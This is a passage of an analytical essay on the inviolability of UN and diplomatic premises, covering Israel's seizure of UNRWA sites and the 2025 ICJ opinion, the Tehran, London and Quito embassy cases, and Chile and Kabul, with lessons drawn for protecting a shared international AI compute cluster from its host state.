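Israeli officials entered the Sheikh Jarrah compound on 8 December 2025, three weeks before the Knesset passed the amendments. Guterres wrote to Netanyahu again on 8 January 2026. Nichols (2026) reported for Reuters that Guterres had threatened to refer Israel to the ICJ unless it repealed the laws and returned the property it had seized. Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the UN, replied on X that Israel was "not fazed" by the threats, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief warns he could refer Israel to ICJ*.

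The Israeli authorities then closed an UNRWA health centre in East Jerusalem, and on 20 January they began to demolish the headquarters. About three weeks later Guterres protested again. According to Ynet's *UN chief threatens legal action against Israel over demolition of UNRWA compound*, he complained of a break-in and a fire at the building and of threats to staff. Under the 1967 letters Israel would have had an express duty to protect the site against all of these.

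In May 2026 the Israeli government approved plans to put an army museum, a recruitment office and an office for the defence minister on the site. Conversion work began on 18 October, according to Jerusalem's deputy mayor. On 1 December the defence minister, Israel Katz, posted photographs and promised to finish the demolition quickly (JNS, *Katz*, 2026).

In August UNRWA accused the Jerusalem municipality of seizing its facilities in Shuafat, a neighbourhood further north. The municipality disputed this and planned to open schools there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UNRWA accuses Jerusalem of seizing Shuafat facilities amid property dispute*.

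On 25 August Israeli forces entered the Qalandia Training Centre, where UNRWA had taught trades for more than seventy years. The National's *Israel swoops on UNRWA training centre in East Jerusalem* (2026) reported that Netanyahu had ordered the operation. An UNRWA official called the centre the agency's last major facility in the city, according to Middle East Monitor's *Israel seized refugee agency’s last major facility in Jerusalem* (2026).

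The centre lies inside Jerusalem's municipal boundary but beyond the barrier Israel built around the city. Unlike the headquarters, it was in use, and staff and trainees were preparing for the school year when the forces arrived. In his next letter, Guterres counted this entry as the fifth unauthorized one by Israel since May. El Balad's *جوتيريس يهدد "إسرائيل" باللجوء لمحكمة العدل الدولية* reported that the forces searched employees, stayed for four days and returned the following Sunday. The municipality is spending more than 40 million shekels on the first stage of an educational complex there, mainly for Arab residents, which will include a boys' high school.

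### The Court's reasoning on premises

On 19 December 2024 the General Assembly asked the ICJ what obligations Israel had, as an occupying power and as a UN member, towards the UN and others working to help Palestinians. Israel submitted a written statement but did not speak at the hearings.

The first difficulty was that Article 105 of the Charter grants the UN its immunities "in the territory of each of its Members", and East Jerusalem is not Israeli territory in international law. The judges held that the article still binds Israel there, because the phrase describes where states ordinarily have jurisdiction and does not limit where the immunities apply. A state that controls occupied land must therefore respect the UN's immunities there. This reading fits the article's purpose, since its drafters in 1945 wanted no member to "hinder in any way the working of the Organization".

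The Court did accept, in Israel's favour, that a state can decide whether to admit a UN body to its own territory, so UNRWA's presence inside Israel depends on Israel's consent. In occupied territory Israel has no sovereignty and cannot make that decision alone. The legal status of the October 2024 laws therefore depends on whether they are applied in Israel or in occupied territory. If East Jerusalem were part of Israel, the Knesset could in principle have ended UNRWA's work there, although Israel would still have had to consult the UN in good faith.

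The judges then considered which buildings count as "premises" under section 3 of the 1946 Convention, because UNRWA has many schools and clinics that look nothing like an embassy or a headquarters. They held that a facility qualifies if the services it provides are part of UNRWA's mandate. A vocational training centre would easily pass this test.

If a building counts as UN premises only while the UN uses it, a host could force the staff out and then argue that the building had lost its protection. The ICJ largely prevented this by leaving it to the UN to determine whether a facility is still UN premises. States must give that determination the greatest weight and can set it aside only for "the most compelling reasons". The judges did not define these reasons, but Israel could hardly rely on the emptiness of a compound that it had itself ordered UNRWA to leave.

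Under the opinion, Article 105 and the Convention also continue to apply to every party in an armed conflict. Military damage to UN buildings may itself breach section 3, a conclusion that matters most in Gaza.

The eleven participating judges voted ten to one that Israel must ensure full respect for the inviolability of UN premises, expressly including UNRWA's, and for the immunity of UN property from interference. The votes on Article 105, the immunities of UN staff and the duty to cooperate with the UN were also ten to one. Vice-President Julia Sebutinde dissented each time, but she joined the others on several humanitarian points, such as the ban on using starvation as a weapon.

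The Assembly did not ask about the consequences of Israel's conduct, although it had done so in its request for the 2024 opinion on the occupation. The judges therefore did not decide whether Israel had broken the Convention, owed compensation or had to let UNRWA return. Their reasoning still comes close to finding a breach. They wrote that the two Knesset laws had directly obstructed UNRWA's operations, and that Israel was not entitled to decide alone whether the agency could be present and withhold cooperation on that basis.

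### Israel's case

Israel's main argument is that UNRWA is no longer a genuine humanitarian body. It told the ICJ that Hamas and other armed groups had infiltrated the agency and that UNRWA employees took part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. It claimed that at least 1,462 of UNRWA's employees in Gaza, nearly 12 per cent, belonged to such groups, and that militants operated from UNRWA schools "as a matter of course". It added that the UN had ignored two decades of warnings. Netanyahu said Israel took over the Qalandia centre because UNRWA employees were involved in terrorism, according to i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026).

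UN investigators examined 19 employees and found that nine might have been involved in the attacks, and the UN dismissed them. The investigators found no evidence, or not enough, against the other ten. A separate review for the Secretary-General in April 2024 concluded that UNRWA had stronger safeguards for its neutrality than comparable bodies but still had some problems, and recommended 50 improvements. The ICJ held that Israel had not substantiated its claim that many UNRWA employees belonged to armed groups, and that nine dismissals did not show that an agency of more than 30,000 people was not neutral.

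The judges also explained how a state must deal with suspected abuse of UN immunities:

1. The state brings its evidence to the UN and cooperates with the UN's internal investigation.
2. The Secretary-General decides whether there is a duty to waive a suspected employee's immunity.
3. If the two sides still disagree on a legal question, they ask the ICJ for an opinion under section 30 of the Convention.

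The Court said that immunities cannot be "a shield" for activities against the UN's purposes, but that a member state may not revoke them on its own judgement. It also held that security is not a general exception to the law of occupation. A state that relies on security must point, in good faith, to a specific rule that allows it.

Israel has a reasonable complaint about this procedure. The UN investigates its own staff, and the Secretary-General, who heads the accused organization, decides whether to waive their immunity. A government that believes UN employees helped to murder its citizens will not want to wait for this process. But taking over a training centre in Jerusalem did not address that complaint. Israel's membership figures were about employees in Gaza, and the takeover did nothing to bring them to trial. Israel also did not need the building to prosecute anyone, because taking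 part in an attack is not an official act. The first of the 2024 laws expressly preserved criminal proceedings against employees.

Israel's second argument is about land ownership. The Land Authority considered the Sheikh Jarrah site state property. The foreign ministry says the Jewish National Fund, which buys land for Jewish settlement, has owned the Qalandia plot since 1937 (Rosenberg 2026, *UN threatens to sue Israel over seizure of UNRWA facility in Jerusalem*). UNRWA replies that Jordan gave it the use of the site in 1952, when Jordan controlled the area.

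Even if Israel is right about the title, that alone would not allow its forces to enter. Austria owns the IAEA's offices in Vienna but needs the Director General's consent to enter them. Section 3 of the 1946 Convention protects UN premises whether or not the UN owns them. An owner with a good claim could negotiate for rent or compensation, or ask the UN to move. Israel's claim would have been stronger if it had objected to the sites in 1967, but it promised then to protect UNRWA's installations.

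The last issue is sovereignty. Danon replied to Guterres's letter about Qalandia that Israel is sovereign in Jerusalem and will apply its own laws there. He added that UNRWA had long ago lost any right to claim immunity, according to Felesteen's *غوتيريس يحذر "إسرائيل" من مواجهة قانونية أمام محكمة العدل الدولية*. Israel rejected the ICJ's opinion, and its actions since have been consistent with that. If Israel is sovereign in East Jerusalem, its 2024 laws withdrew the host's consent. But section 3 binds even a sovereign host, so sovereignty might justify asking UNRWA to leave, though not demolishing the headquarters while the UN still claimed it.

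### Vice-President Sebutinde's reasons

Sebutinde agreed that the ICJ could answer the Assembly's question but thought it should have been much more cautious. According to the Court's summary, she worried that the judges were reopening matters from earlier opinions and prejudging South Africa's pending genocide case against Israel. She also saw a risk of bypassing the principle that the Court settles disputes between states only with their consent.

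The majority answered that the earlier opinions could not have dealt with laws the Knesset passed in October 2024, and that the genocide case concerns different obligations and facts. On consent, they relied on the 2024 opinion, in which the Court had already rejected the arguments for declining such a request.

Her other objections were about the evidence. She thought the majority had given too little weight to Israel's claim that Hamas had infiltrated UNRWA, and to the difficulty of fighting in a crowded city where Hamas used hospitals and schools for military purposes. She also doubted how well anyone could verify information from Gaza. The majority pointed to a large UN dossier, 45 written statements and the explanations they had requested from Israel, the UN and Palestine in August 2025.

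The criticism has some merit for the findings on aid to Gaza, where the facts were changing weekly and Israel contested many of them. It affects the ruling on premises much less, because that ruling did not depend on whether UNRWA was neutral. Even if the judges had believed more of Israel's evidence, they would have required Israel to use the same procedure for its complaints.

### Section 30 and the unused threat

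The UN's strongest legal remedy against a member is Section 30 of the 1946 Convention, under which both sides accept an advisory opinion from the ICJ as decisive. If the UN used it against Israel, it would be asking the ICJ a legal question, although news reports have described this as suing Israel.

The UN has used section 30 before. In 1998 its Economic and Social Council asked the ICJ whether Malaysia had to protect a UN expert from defamation suits over a magazine interview. In 1999 the ICJ advised that he was immune, and that national courts could set aside the Secretary-General's finding of immunity only for the most compelling reasons. The 2025 opinion adopted this test for premises. In 1989 the council had asked about an expert whom Romania would not allow to travel. Romania had made a reservation to section 30, so the council relied only on its general power under the Charter to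 ask the court legal questions.

The General Assembly also relied on that general power in December 2024, although Israel has no such reservation. The Assembly noted in its resolution that a dispute over the Convention might exist, but did not make the request under section 30. This let the judges address food, aid and the law of occupation as well as immunities, but it also lets Israel call the answer merely advisory. The UN does not seem to treat the 2025 opinion as decisive under section 30, since Guterres still wrote in 2026 that "a situation may arise in which a dispute has crystallized".

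Guterres raised the possibility of going to the Court in January 2026, again after the demolition began, and again after the Qalandia takeover. El Balad reported on 2 September that he had not begun proceedings, and no request appears to have followed. He cannot make one himself, because the Charter gives that power to the General Assembly, the Security Council and other bodies that the Assembly authorizes. He copied his last letter to the presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council, possibly to prepare them for a vote.

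A section 30 request could still add to the 2025 opinion. The Assembly could ask directly whether Israel broke the Convention in Sheikh Jarrah and Qalandia, and what it owes the UN as a result. In his last letter, Guterres reserved the UN's right to claim compensation, and a decisive answer would help establish that claim. But the 2025 opinion took ten months, and a new one would come after the army had built on the site.

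### When the host refuses to comply

The UN used most of the remedies available to an organization, but UNRWA did not get any buildings back. The UN protested, won a vote in the General Assembly and obtained a favourable opinion from the International Court of Justice. In an October 2024 statement, the Security Council's members demanded that all parties allow UNRWA to do its work. Hadja Lahbib, a European commissioner, called the demolition a breach of the 1946 Convention, according to TRT Haber's *AB'den İsrail'e UNRWA'nın faaliyetlerine izin verme çağrısı*.

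Even a section 30 opinion would depend on Israel's willingness to obey it. The Charter lets a state take a disobeyed ICJ judgment to the Security Council, but that provision does not cover advisory opinions. Another party to the Convention could instead bring its own case against Israel under section 30. That could produce a binding judgment and, much sooner, provisional measures, which are binding orders the Court can make while a case is pending. The claimant state would have to persuade the judges that it had a legal interest in the UN's buildings.

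Binding orders have limits too. In January 2024, the ICJ ordered Israel to ensure basic services and humanitarian aid in Gaza, in the case brought by South Africa. Israel blocked all aid to the territory from 2 March to 18 May 2025. One reason it gave was that Hamas was stealing the supplies.

UNRWA also lacked the bargaining power that ESO had in Chile. ESO could threaten to take its telescopes elsewhere, which the Chilean government did not want, whereas Israel wanted UNRWA to leave Jerusalem. An organization's usefulness to its host therefore matters at least as much as the remedies in its treaty. A shared AI cluster would start with more bargaining power than UNRWA had, since its host would presumably want the investment and the computing power. But a host that wanted the machines for itself might not mind if the other owners left, as long as the machines stayed.

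The occupation makes the case unusual. It helps the UN legally, because Israel could not simply withdraw its consent to UNRWA's presence. A host with undisputed sovereignty could, and the organization would then be negotiating when and on what terms to leave. But the occupation probably also makes Israel less likely to comply. If Israel accepted the ruling on premises, it would be accepting that its law does not decide who may work in East Jerusalem, and so giving up part of its claim to the city. An ordinary host could back down over a police raid without conceding anything about its territory.

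## Embassies in Tehran, London and Quito

UNRWA had a favourable court opinion but could not retaliate against Israel in kind. An embassy's home government can, because the host has embassies too. The cases of Tehran, London and Quito show the consequences a government faces when it breaks the law on embassies, and help to test whether an organization could impose the same consequences.

### Article 22 and why states obey it

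Almost every state is a party to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. The text is in the Centre for International Law's *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961). Article 22 has three paragraphs:

1. The premises of the mission are inviolable, and the host's agents may not enter them without the consent of the head of the mission.
2. The host has a "special duty" to take all appropriate steps to protect the premises against intrusion or damage, and to prevent disturbance of the mission's peace or impairment of its dignity.
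3. The premises, the property on them and the mission's vehicles are immune from search, requisition, attachment (seizure by court order) and execution.

The article makes no exception for emergencies, as the debate over fires at CERN showed. Denza (2009) explains in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* that the host may not enter without consent even when the mission abuses its protection.

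Governments mostly accept such a strict rule because of reciprocity. Every state that receives embassies also sends them, so Denza describes its diplomats abroad as "in a sense hostages". A government that searches a rival's embassy for documents risks having its own embassy searched in the rival's capital.

Reciprocity does not give a wronged state a legal right to raid an embassy in return. Article 47 lets a state apply a rule restrictively to a country that does the same, but it does not let the state ignore the rule. The usual lawful response is to expel diplomats or break off relations. Still, a government that storms an embassy cannot be sure that the other side will respond lawfully.

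The host also has lawful ways to deal with a troublesome embassy. Under Article 9 it can declare any diplomat *persona non grata* (unwelcome) at any time without giving reasons, and the sending state must then recall the diplomat or end his functions. If that is not enough, the host can break off relations and close the embassy.

### Tehran: failing to protect, then approving

On 4 November 1979 a group of Iranian students attacked the US embassy in Tehran. They were angry that the United States had admitted the Shah, whom a revolution had overthrown earlier that year. They captured the whole compound in about three hours, and no police came despite repeated calls for help. They took the staff hostage and seized the archives.

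The United States went to the ICJ on 29 November. On 15 December the judges unanimously ordered Iran to return the embassy and release the hostages at once, and Iran's foreign minister publicly rejected the order the next day. Iran never appeared in court, and its only defence was in two letters from the minister.

The International Court of Justice's final ruling, *Diplomatic and Consular Staff (Judgment)* (1980), divides the events into two phases, the first of which is the attack itself. The students held no official position, so Iran was directly responsible for their acts only if it had told them to carry out the attack. Three days earlier, Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, had urged students to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel. The judges considered this too general to count as an order, and noted that the students claimed the plan as their own. Khomeini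 reportedly telephoned his congratulations on the evening of the attack, but that did not retroactively make it an act of the state.

Iran was responsible for failing to act, because the second paragraph of Article 22 required it to protect the embassy. The judges concluded from Iran's conduct on other occasions that it knew its duty and had the means to perform it. When gunmen seized the same embassy in February 1979, Revolutionary Guards arrived promptly with a deputy prime minister and freed the ambassador. The prime minister later apologized and offered to pay for the damage. On 1 November the police protected the embassy from a large crowd. On 6 November, while the Americans were still captive, the authorities quickly got intruders out of an Iraqi consulate.

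The second phase began when the authorities approved of the occupation. On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the Shah and his property. The judges found that this turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state and the students into its agents. Iran was now also breaking paragraphs 1 and 3 of Article 22, which restrict what the host's own agents may do.

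These two kinds of responsibility require different proof. A claimant who accuses a host of failing to protect a building has to show that the host could have done more, so a government that had lost control of its police might have a good defence, but it loses that defence if it endorses the occupation. An organization whose headquarters agreement does not mention a duty to protect may find a failure to protect harder to prove than the United States did, so the owners of a shared AI cluster would want their agreement to state that duty.

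Iran's letters to the International Court of Justice described the hostage crisis as a marginal part of a larger problem, 25 years of US interference that included the 1953 coup. Iranian officials also called the embassy a den of spies. The court answered that Iran had offered no evidence, and that proof of spying would not have helped its case. It called diplomatic law a "self-contained régime" with its own remedies for abuse, and said Iran could have expelled the diplomats or closed the embassy.

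The International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to two that Iran had broken its obligations, according to the summary in its *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980). It unanimously ordered Iran to release the hostages. The Court also expressed concern about the failed US military operation to rescue them in April 1980, but held that it had no bearing on the Court's judgment of Iran's conduct. In his dissent, the Soviet judge, Platon Morozov, thought the United States had lost any right to reparations, partly because it had frozen Iranian assets and so acted as a judge in its own case.

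The judgment did not free the hostages, and they came home only after a financial settlement. The United States had frozen about 12 billion dollars of Iranian assets in November 1979, and in April 1980 it broke off relations and cut most trade. That September Iraq invaded Iran, which then needed the money badly. Algeria brokered an agreement on 19 January 1981, and the last 52 hostages left the next day, after 444 days in captivity. The United States agreed to release the assets and not to interfere in Iran's internal affairs. Part of the money repaid Iran's bank loans, and a new tribunal in The Hague took over commercial claims between the two sides.

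The United States also gave up its case before the ICJ, which had ordered Iran to pay reparation but had not yet fixed the amount. The last decision in the case dates from 12 May 1981 (*Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran*, 2021). Denza credits the judgment with helping the United States keep international support and eventually secure the hostages' release. That is plausible, but the frozen assets gave Iran a more direct reason to settle.

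### London: a siege, a statute and a threat

British soldiers stormed the Iranian embassy in London in May 1980 to rescue hostages held by gunmen. Iran, which was still holding the American diplomats, had consented to the rescue.

On 17 April 1984 somebody in the Libyan mission in St James's Square, London, fired at people demonstrating against Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. The shots killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher, and wounded several demonstrators. Armed police surrounded the building but did not go in. Within hours Libyan forces had surrounded the British embassy in Tripoli, and thousands of British people lived and worked in Libya. Reciprocity therefore gave Britain a practical reason, as well as a legal one, to obey Article 22.

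Britain broke off relations and gave the occupants a deadline to leave. On 27 April they came out, and the police questioned them and put them on a plane. Everyone in the building, including whoever had fired the shots, left England "under the shield of immunity", as Denza puts it. This was a serious consequence of keeping the rule, and critics called for changes to the Convention. The British government decided not to seek any, since weaker immunities would also have exposed its own diplomats.

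British police searched the Libyan embassy in London only after the Libyans had left and their diplomatic status had ended. Whether the search was lawful depends on Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which requires a host to "respect and protect" a mission's premises after a break in relations. Britain considered this a weaker duty than inviolability, but the ICJ had written in 1980 that inviolability itself continues. The same question arose over Mexico's embassy in Quito.

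Parliament then passed the Diplomatic and Consular Premises Act 1987, under which land has diplomatic status in British law only if the foreign secretary accepts it as diplomatic premises. The foreign secretary can withdraw that status if a state stops using the land for its mission, but must first be satisfied that international law permits this and must consider matters such as public safety and national security. In 1988 the government applied the Act to a Cambodian embassy that diplomats had abandoned and squatters had occupied.

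In June 2012 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, took refuge in Ecuador's embassy in London to avoid extradition to Sweden. In August Britain wrote to Ecuador that the 1987 Act offered a legal basis for arresting him inside the building. Britain would have argued that sheltering a fugitive is not a purpose of a diplomatic mission. That argument was weak because Ecuador's diplomats were still working there every day and Article 22 has no exception for misuse. Since the Act allows only what international law permits, a British court might well have stopped the minister.

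The threat also failed politically. Ecuador granted Assange asylum the next day, and foreign ministers of the Organization of American States (OAS) met and reaffirmed the inviolability of embassies. Britain assured Ecuador that it was not threatening to enter. The police waited almost seven years and arrested Assange in April 2019, after a new Ecuadorian government had ended his asylum and invited them in.

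The 1987 Act shows how a host can remove a building's protected status before entering it. If a host government could decide when an AI cluster had stopped serving its official purpose, it could end the cluster's protection by decree and then send in the police. The owners could prevent this by including in the headquarters agreement the rule that the ICJ applied to UNRWA, which largely leaves that decision to the organization.

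### Quito: an arrest inside the embassy

On 17 December 2023 Jorge Glas, a former vice-president of Ecuador, went to Mexico's embassy in Quito and asked for protection. Ecuadorian courts had convicted him of bribery and illicit association, and he was also facing trial for embezzlement.

The International Court of Justice's *Embassy of Mexico in Quito (Mexico v. Ecuador)* (2024) sets out what happened next. On 29 February 2024 Ecuador asked for consent to arrest Glas inside the embassy, and Mexico refused. On 4 April Ecuador declared the Mexican ambassador *persona non grata* over remarks by Mexico's president about Ecuador's elections. The next day Mexico granted Glas asylum. Ecuador called this unlawful and refused to let him leave the country, but promised to keep protecting the embassy. At about ten that night armed Ecuadorian officers entered the embassy, restrained the deputy head of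 mission, Roberto Canseco, and took Glas away. Expreso's *CIJ programa nueva fase del litigio entre Ecuador y México* describes officers climbing over walls and fences.

President Daniel Noboa had authorized the entry. His foreign minister defended it by saying that Glas might flee at any moment and that the asylum was unlawful. Latin American treaties of 1933 and 1954 allow asylum in embassies for political offences but not for ordinary crimes, so Ecuador had an arguable case against the asylum, but that did not give it a right to enter. The ICJ had already rejected similar reasoning in the Tehran case, and Ecuador could have refused Glas safe passage and waited outside, as Britain did with Assange. Ecuador's National Court of Justice held on 17 April that entering a mission always requires the consent of its head.

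Mexico broke off relations with Ecuador on 6 April and sued it five days later. Nicaragua also broke off relations, and Venezuela closed its embassy in Quito. The Permanent Council of the OAS condemned the raid that month, according to Entre Líneas' *México pide neutralidad a Mónica Palencia al asumir presidencia del Consejo*.

Mexico asked the ICJ for provisional measures to protect its empty embassy and its diplomats' homes until a final judgment. Ecuador promised in court to protect the property and let Mexico remove it. Mexico replied that Ecuador's foreign ministry had made a similar promise only hours before the raid. On 23 May 2024 the judges unanimously refused the measures. They held that promises made publicly and unconditionally before the Court are legally binding, and that the Court had to presume Ecuador would keep its promises in good faith. They therefore saw no urgency, though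 they stressed that inviolability is fundamental. Ecuador's lawyers had promised inviolability only "in so far as Article 45 of the Vienna Convention requires" it, and the judges did not rule on how much Article 45 requires.

The refusal was only a partial defeat for Mexico, because Ecuador had taken on a new legal obligation and the judges did not decide whether the raid was lawful. But the measures Mexico requested would not have undone the raid even if granted, because none concerned Glas.

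The case has moved slowly since. Mexico wanted 9 to 12 months for its first written argument, and the International Court of Justice (2024) gave it until April 2025 and Ecuador until January 2026. In February 2026 the Court allowed a second round of written arguments. According to Vanguardia's *Se alarga pleito México-Ecuador*, Mexico's reply was due on 25 August 2026 and Ecuador's answer is due on 25 February 2027. In November, El Imparcial's *Batalla legal de México vs Ecuador ante la Corte Internacional* (2026) still described the case as open.

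Ecuador has also sued Mexico over the asylum, and the second round has the same timetable in both cases. Infobae's *Corte Internacional de Justicia fijó plazo a Ecuador para responder a México* (2026) reports that Mexico has counterclaimed under the 1954 treaty. Ecuador filed this suit on 29 April 2024, more than three weeks after the raid. If it had sued before the raid, it could have tested its complaint about the asylum without entering the embassy.

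### What the offending governments paid

Iran and Ecuador broke Article 22 as host states. Libya's main offence was misusing its own mission in London, but it also besieged the British embassy in Tripoli.

| | Iran, 1979 | Libya, 1984 | Ecuador, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it get what it wanted? | No, the United States never handed over the Shah | Partly, its staff went home without a trial | Yes, Ecuador imprisoned Glas |
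| Relations with the injured state | Broken off in 1980, with no embassies reopened for more than forty years | Broken off until 1999 | Still broken off in 2026 |
| Economic cost | Frozen assets and a trade embargo | No comparable freeze over the shooting | No sanctions from Mexico comparable to those on Iran |
| Compensation | None, because the settlement ended the claim | Paid to Fletcher's family in 1999 | Undecided |

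Ecuador has faced few consequences for the raid so far. The new tariffs in its dispute with Mexico apply to Mexican goods, and Mexican President Claudia Sheinbaum played them down, according to La Razón's *Extienden casi un año litigio México-Ecuador* (2026). Security officials from both countries attended the same meeting at a drug-control conference in Buenos Aires in 2026, as Excélsior's *México y Ecuador revisan agenda de seguridad pese a ruptura de relaciones* reported. Mónica Palencia, whose ministry was responsible for the police at the time of the raid, became chair of the OAS council that had condemned it. The chair passed to Ecuador by alphabetical rotation, but Ecuador had chosen her as its ambassador.

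El Litoral's *México exigió a Ecuador admitir la "invasión" a su embajada en 2024* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Sheinbaum demanded redress before relations could resume. Rafael Correa, Ecuador's president during the Assange affair, thinks his country has lost more than Mexico from the break because Mexico's economy is so much larger. He calls for Ecuador to apologize and hand Glas over in ABC Color's *Expresidente Correa exige que Ecuador se disculpe con México para normalizar relaciones* (2026). But he gave no figures for the losses, and he has a political stake in the dispute because Glas was his vice-president and Noboa is his opponent.

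The difference between Iran and Ecuador has two likely causes. First, the United States froze 12 billion dollars of Iran's money, which few countries could have done, and Mexico could not put similar pressure on Ecuador. Second, Iran had to keep holding the hostages in order to use them, so the pressure on it grew each month, and it could release them in return for relief. Ecuador finished its raid in one night, and once Glas was in prison, Mexico could only punish Ecuador for what had already happened.

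A host that seized an AI cluster to run it would be in Iran's position, because it would need power, spare parts and skilled staff for months, and the other owners could try to cut off all three. A host that entered for one night to copy the model weights would be in Ecuador's position, because later sanctions could not undo the copying.

### Organizations without embassies

An international organization cannot retaliate in kind, because it has no territory and therefore no foreign diplomats in its power. Even Austria's mission to the IAEA is in Vienna, on Austrian soil. Denza notes that many agreements with organizations use the Vienna Convention as a point of reference for their premises and senior staff, so those agreements contain the inviolability rule without the threat of retaliation that makes states obey it.

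The cases above weaken this contrast somewhat. The United States did not occupy Iran's embassy in Washington, and Mexico did not raid Ecuador's in Mexico City. Both countries broke off relations and went to court, and the United States also froze Iranian assets and stopped trade. An organization's members can also expel a host's ambassadors or restrict trade with it. If ten governments did so together, the host would suffer more than Ecuador did when Mexico and Nicaragua broke off relations.

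An organization's members are less certain to respond to a raid than a state whose embassy is raided. Mexico treated Ecuador's raid on its embassy in Quito as an attack on Mexico and broke off relations within a day. A member of an organization owns only a share of the building, so its government has less reason to give up trade or a military alliance with the host over it, and every member would prefer that the others take those losses. In the UNRWA case, UN members responded mostly with statements and votes.

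Members of a raided organization may also lack the legal right to freeze the host's assets. They can always expel diplomats or withdraw aid, but freezing a government's assets normally breaks an obligation to that government, and the usual justification is that the government broke the law first. The United States could use this justification in 1979 because it was itself the injured state. When a host raids an organization, the injured party is the organization, and international lawyers disagree about whether its members may take such measures on its behalf. The owners of an AI cluster could largely avoid this dispute by having the host promise inviolability to each of them.

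For some hosts, concern for their reputation takes the place of reciprocity. Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands each host many organizations, and a raid on one would alarm the rest. This concern is weaker in a country that hosts only one organization, or that values the machines on the premises more than its reputation as a host.

A host with a serious grievance may also be more likely to violate an organization's premises than an embassy's, because it may have no lawful way to end the relationship. The judges in the Tehran case could insist on inviolability, even for an embassy used for spying, because Iran was free to close the embassy. Austria cannot close the IAEA's headquarters, and it has no general power to dismiss the Director General. Switzerland can end its agreement with CERN on two years' notice, which may protect the laboratory a little by giving an aggrieved government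 a lawful alternative to forced entry.

The owners of an AI cluster could recreate some of the reciprocity between embassies by dividing the cluster into several sites, each in a different member's territory. A government that raided the site it hosted would then risk losing its share of the others. Several sites would cost more than one large site and might make it harder to train a single large model.

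## Santiago 1973 and Kabul 1996

An elected president authorized the raid on Mexico's embassy in Quito, whereas the military junta that seized power in Chile in September 1973 mostly stayed out of embassies and international premises, as its predecessors had promised. Its secret police did murder a UN official in 1976. The Taliban took former president Najibullah out of a UN compound within hours of entering Kabul in September 1996 and killed him. Two well-known cases can show how a new regime might reason, but not how often new regimes respect treaties.

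### A coup does not cancel a treaty

International law treats a state as a lasting legal person and its government as the body that acts for it. Treaties bind the state, so a new regime inherits them however it came to power. Commissioner Findlay, who ruled on American claims against Venezuela in the nineteenth century, gave the practical reason in *Case of Melville E. Day and David E. Garrison* (United Nations, 2012). He argued that if a state could drop its obligations whenever its rulers changed, no nation could rely on an agreement with another.

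The best-known ruling on unlawful governments concerns Costa Rica. Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, overthrew the president in January 1917 and governed for about thirty months. The next government annulled his contracts, and Britain objected on behalf of a bank and an oil company. The two countries asked William Taft, the US Chief Justice, to arbitrate, and his award is in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923). Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had violated its constitution and so had never led a real government. Taft answered that on this view no revolution could create a new government. He asked instead whether Tinoco had controlled the country without a rival, and found that he had. Taft therefore treated Tinoco's government as a link in the continuity of the state, though he rejected most of Britain's claims for other reasons.

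Costa Rica also pointed out that Britain and other powers had refused to recognize Tinoco's government. Taft accepted that such a refusal is normally evidence that a regime lacks control, but gave it less weight when it is based on how the regime took power. By this reasoning, a junta cannot escape a headquarters agreement by arguing that nobody recognizes it.

Recognition does affect what a regime can obtain from other countries. Twenty countries recognized Tinoco's government, but the United States, Britain, France and Italy did not. Costa Rica could not sign the Treaty of Versailles, although Tinoco had declared war on Germany. The US government also warned its citizens that it would not support claims arising from business with him. This must have discouraged lenders, but none of these measures removed him quickly.

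A dispute over recognition can leave an organization unsure who acts for its host country. After 1996 the Taliban held Kabul, while the government they had driven out kept Afghanistan's seat at the UN. If that happened in a country hosting a shared AI cluster, both sides might claim the right to appoint an arbitrator or end the headquarters agreement. The cluster's owners could settle in advance which of them decides who may act for the host, and still require whoever controls the site to protect and supply it.

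A new regime also inherits the state's rights. Chile's 1963 agreement with the European Southern Observatory (ESO) allowed either side to end it on twelve months' notice, so the junta had a lawful way to make ESO leave but did not use it.

### Embassies and observatories under the junta

General Augusto Pinochet and the other commanders overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973. Several thousand people then sought refuge in foreign embassies in Santiago. The junta posted police outside to stop more from getting in, but it generally left those inside alone and let most of them go abroad, often after long delays. It also allowed the UN's refugee agency to run shelters for foreigners who had fled to Chile from other dictatorships and now feared arrest.

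The junta's restraint had limits. Troops exchanged fire with the Cuban embassy on the day of the coup, and the junta broke off relations and sent the Cubans home. When the Swedish ambassador, Harald Edelstam, took the empty building under his protection and sheltered people there, the junta expelled him in December, as diplomatic law permits. In November 1974 agents threw the body of a woman who had died under torture over the wall of the Italian embassy. This grossly breached the duty to protect the embassy's peace and dignity, though nobody had entered to arrest a refugee.

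The UN's economic commission, now called ECLAC, kept its headquarters in Santiago throughout the dictatorship. ESO kept observing at La Silla and began using a new 3.6-metre telescope there in 1976. The junta later extended ESO's immunities to new sites and gave it the land around Paranal. Police came to Paranal only in 1995, under an elected government.

The junta had little reason to violate the treaties, so its restraint may not show that they worked. A telescope on a desert mountain would not have helped it find its opponents or control the army, and ECLAC mostly produced economic studies. The embassies are better evidence, because they sheltered people the junta would have liked to arrest. But exile also removed those people from Chilean politics, and it did much less diplomatic damage than dozens of raids would have.

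### The murder of Carmelo Soria

Carmelo Soria, a Spanish and Chilean national, ran the publications section of ECLAC's demographic centre in Santiago. He was also a communist, according to The Diplomat in Spain (2023). On 14 July 1976, agents of the DINA, the secret police, kidnapped him as he left work and later killed him (Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, *Carmelo Espinoza v. Chile*, 2003). They left his body and his car in a stream, presumably to make his death look like an accident.

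The inviolability of ECLAC's offices could not protect Soria in the street. His immunity did not help him either, because the UN can invoke immunity only against an arrest or prosecution it knows about. The DINA's secrecy suggests that the regime expected consequences for killing a UN official and tried to avoid them, but the prospect of consequences did not prevent the killing. The Houthi authorities in Yemen, by contrast, have detained UN staff openly.

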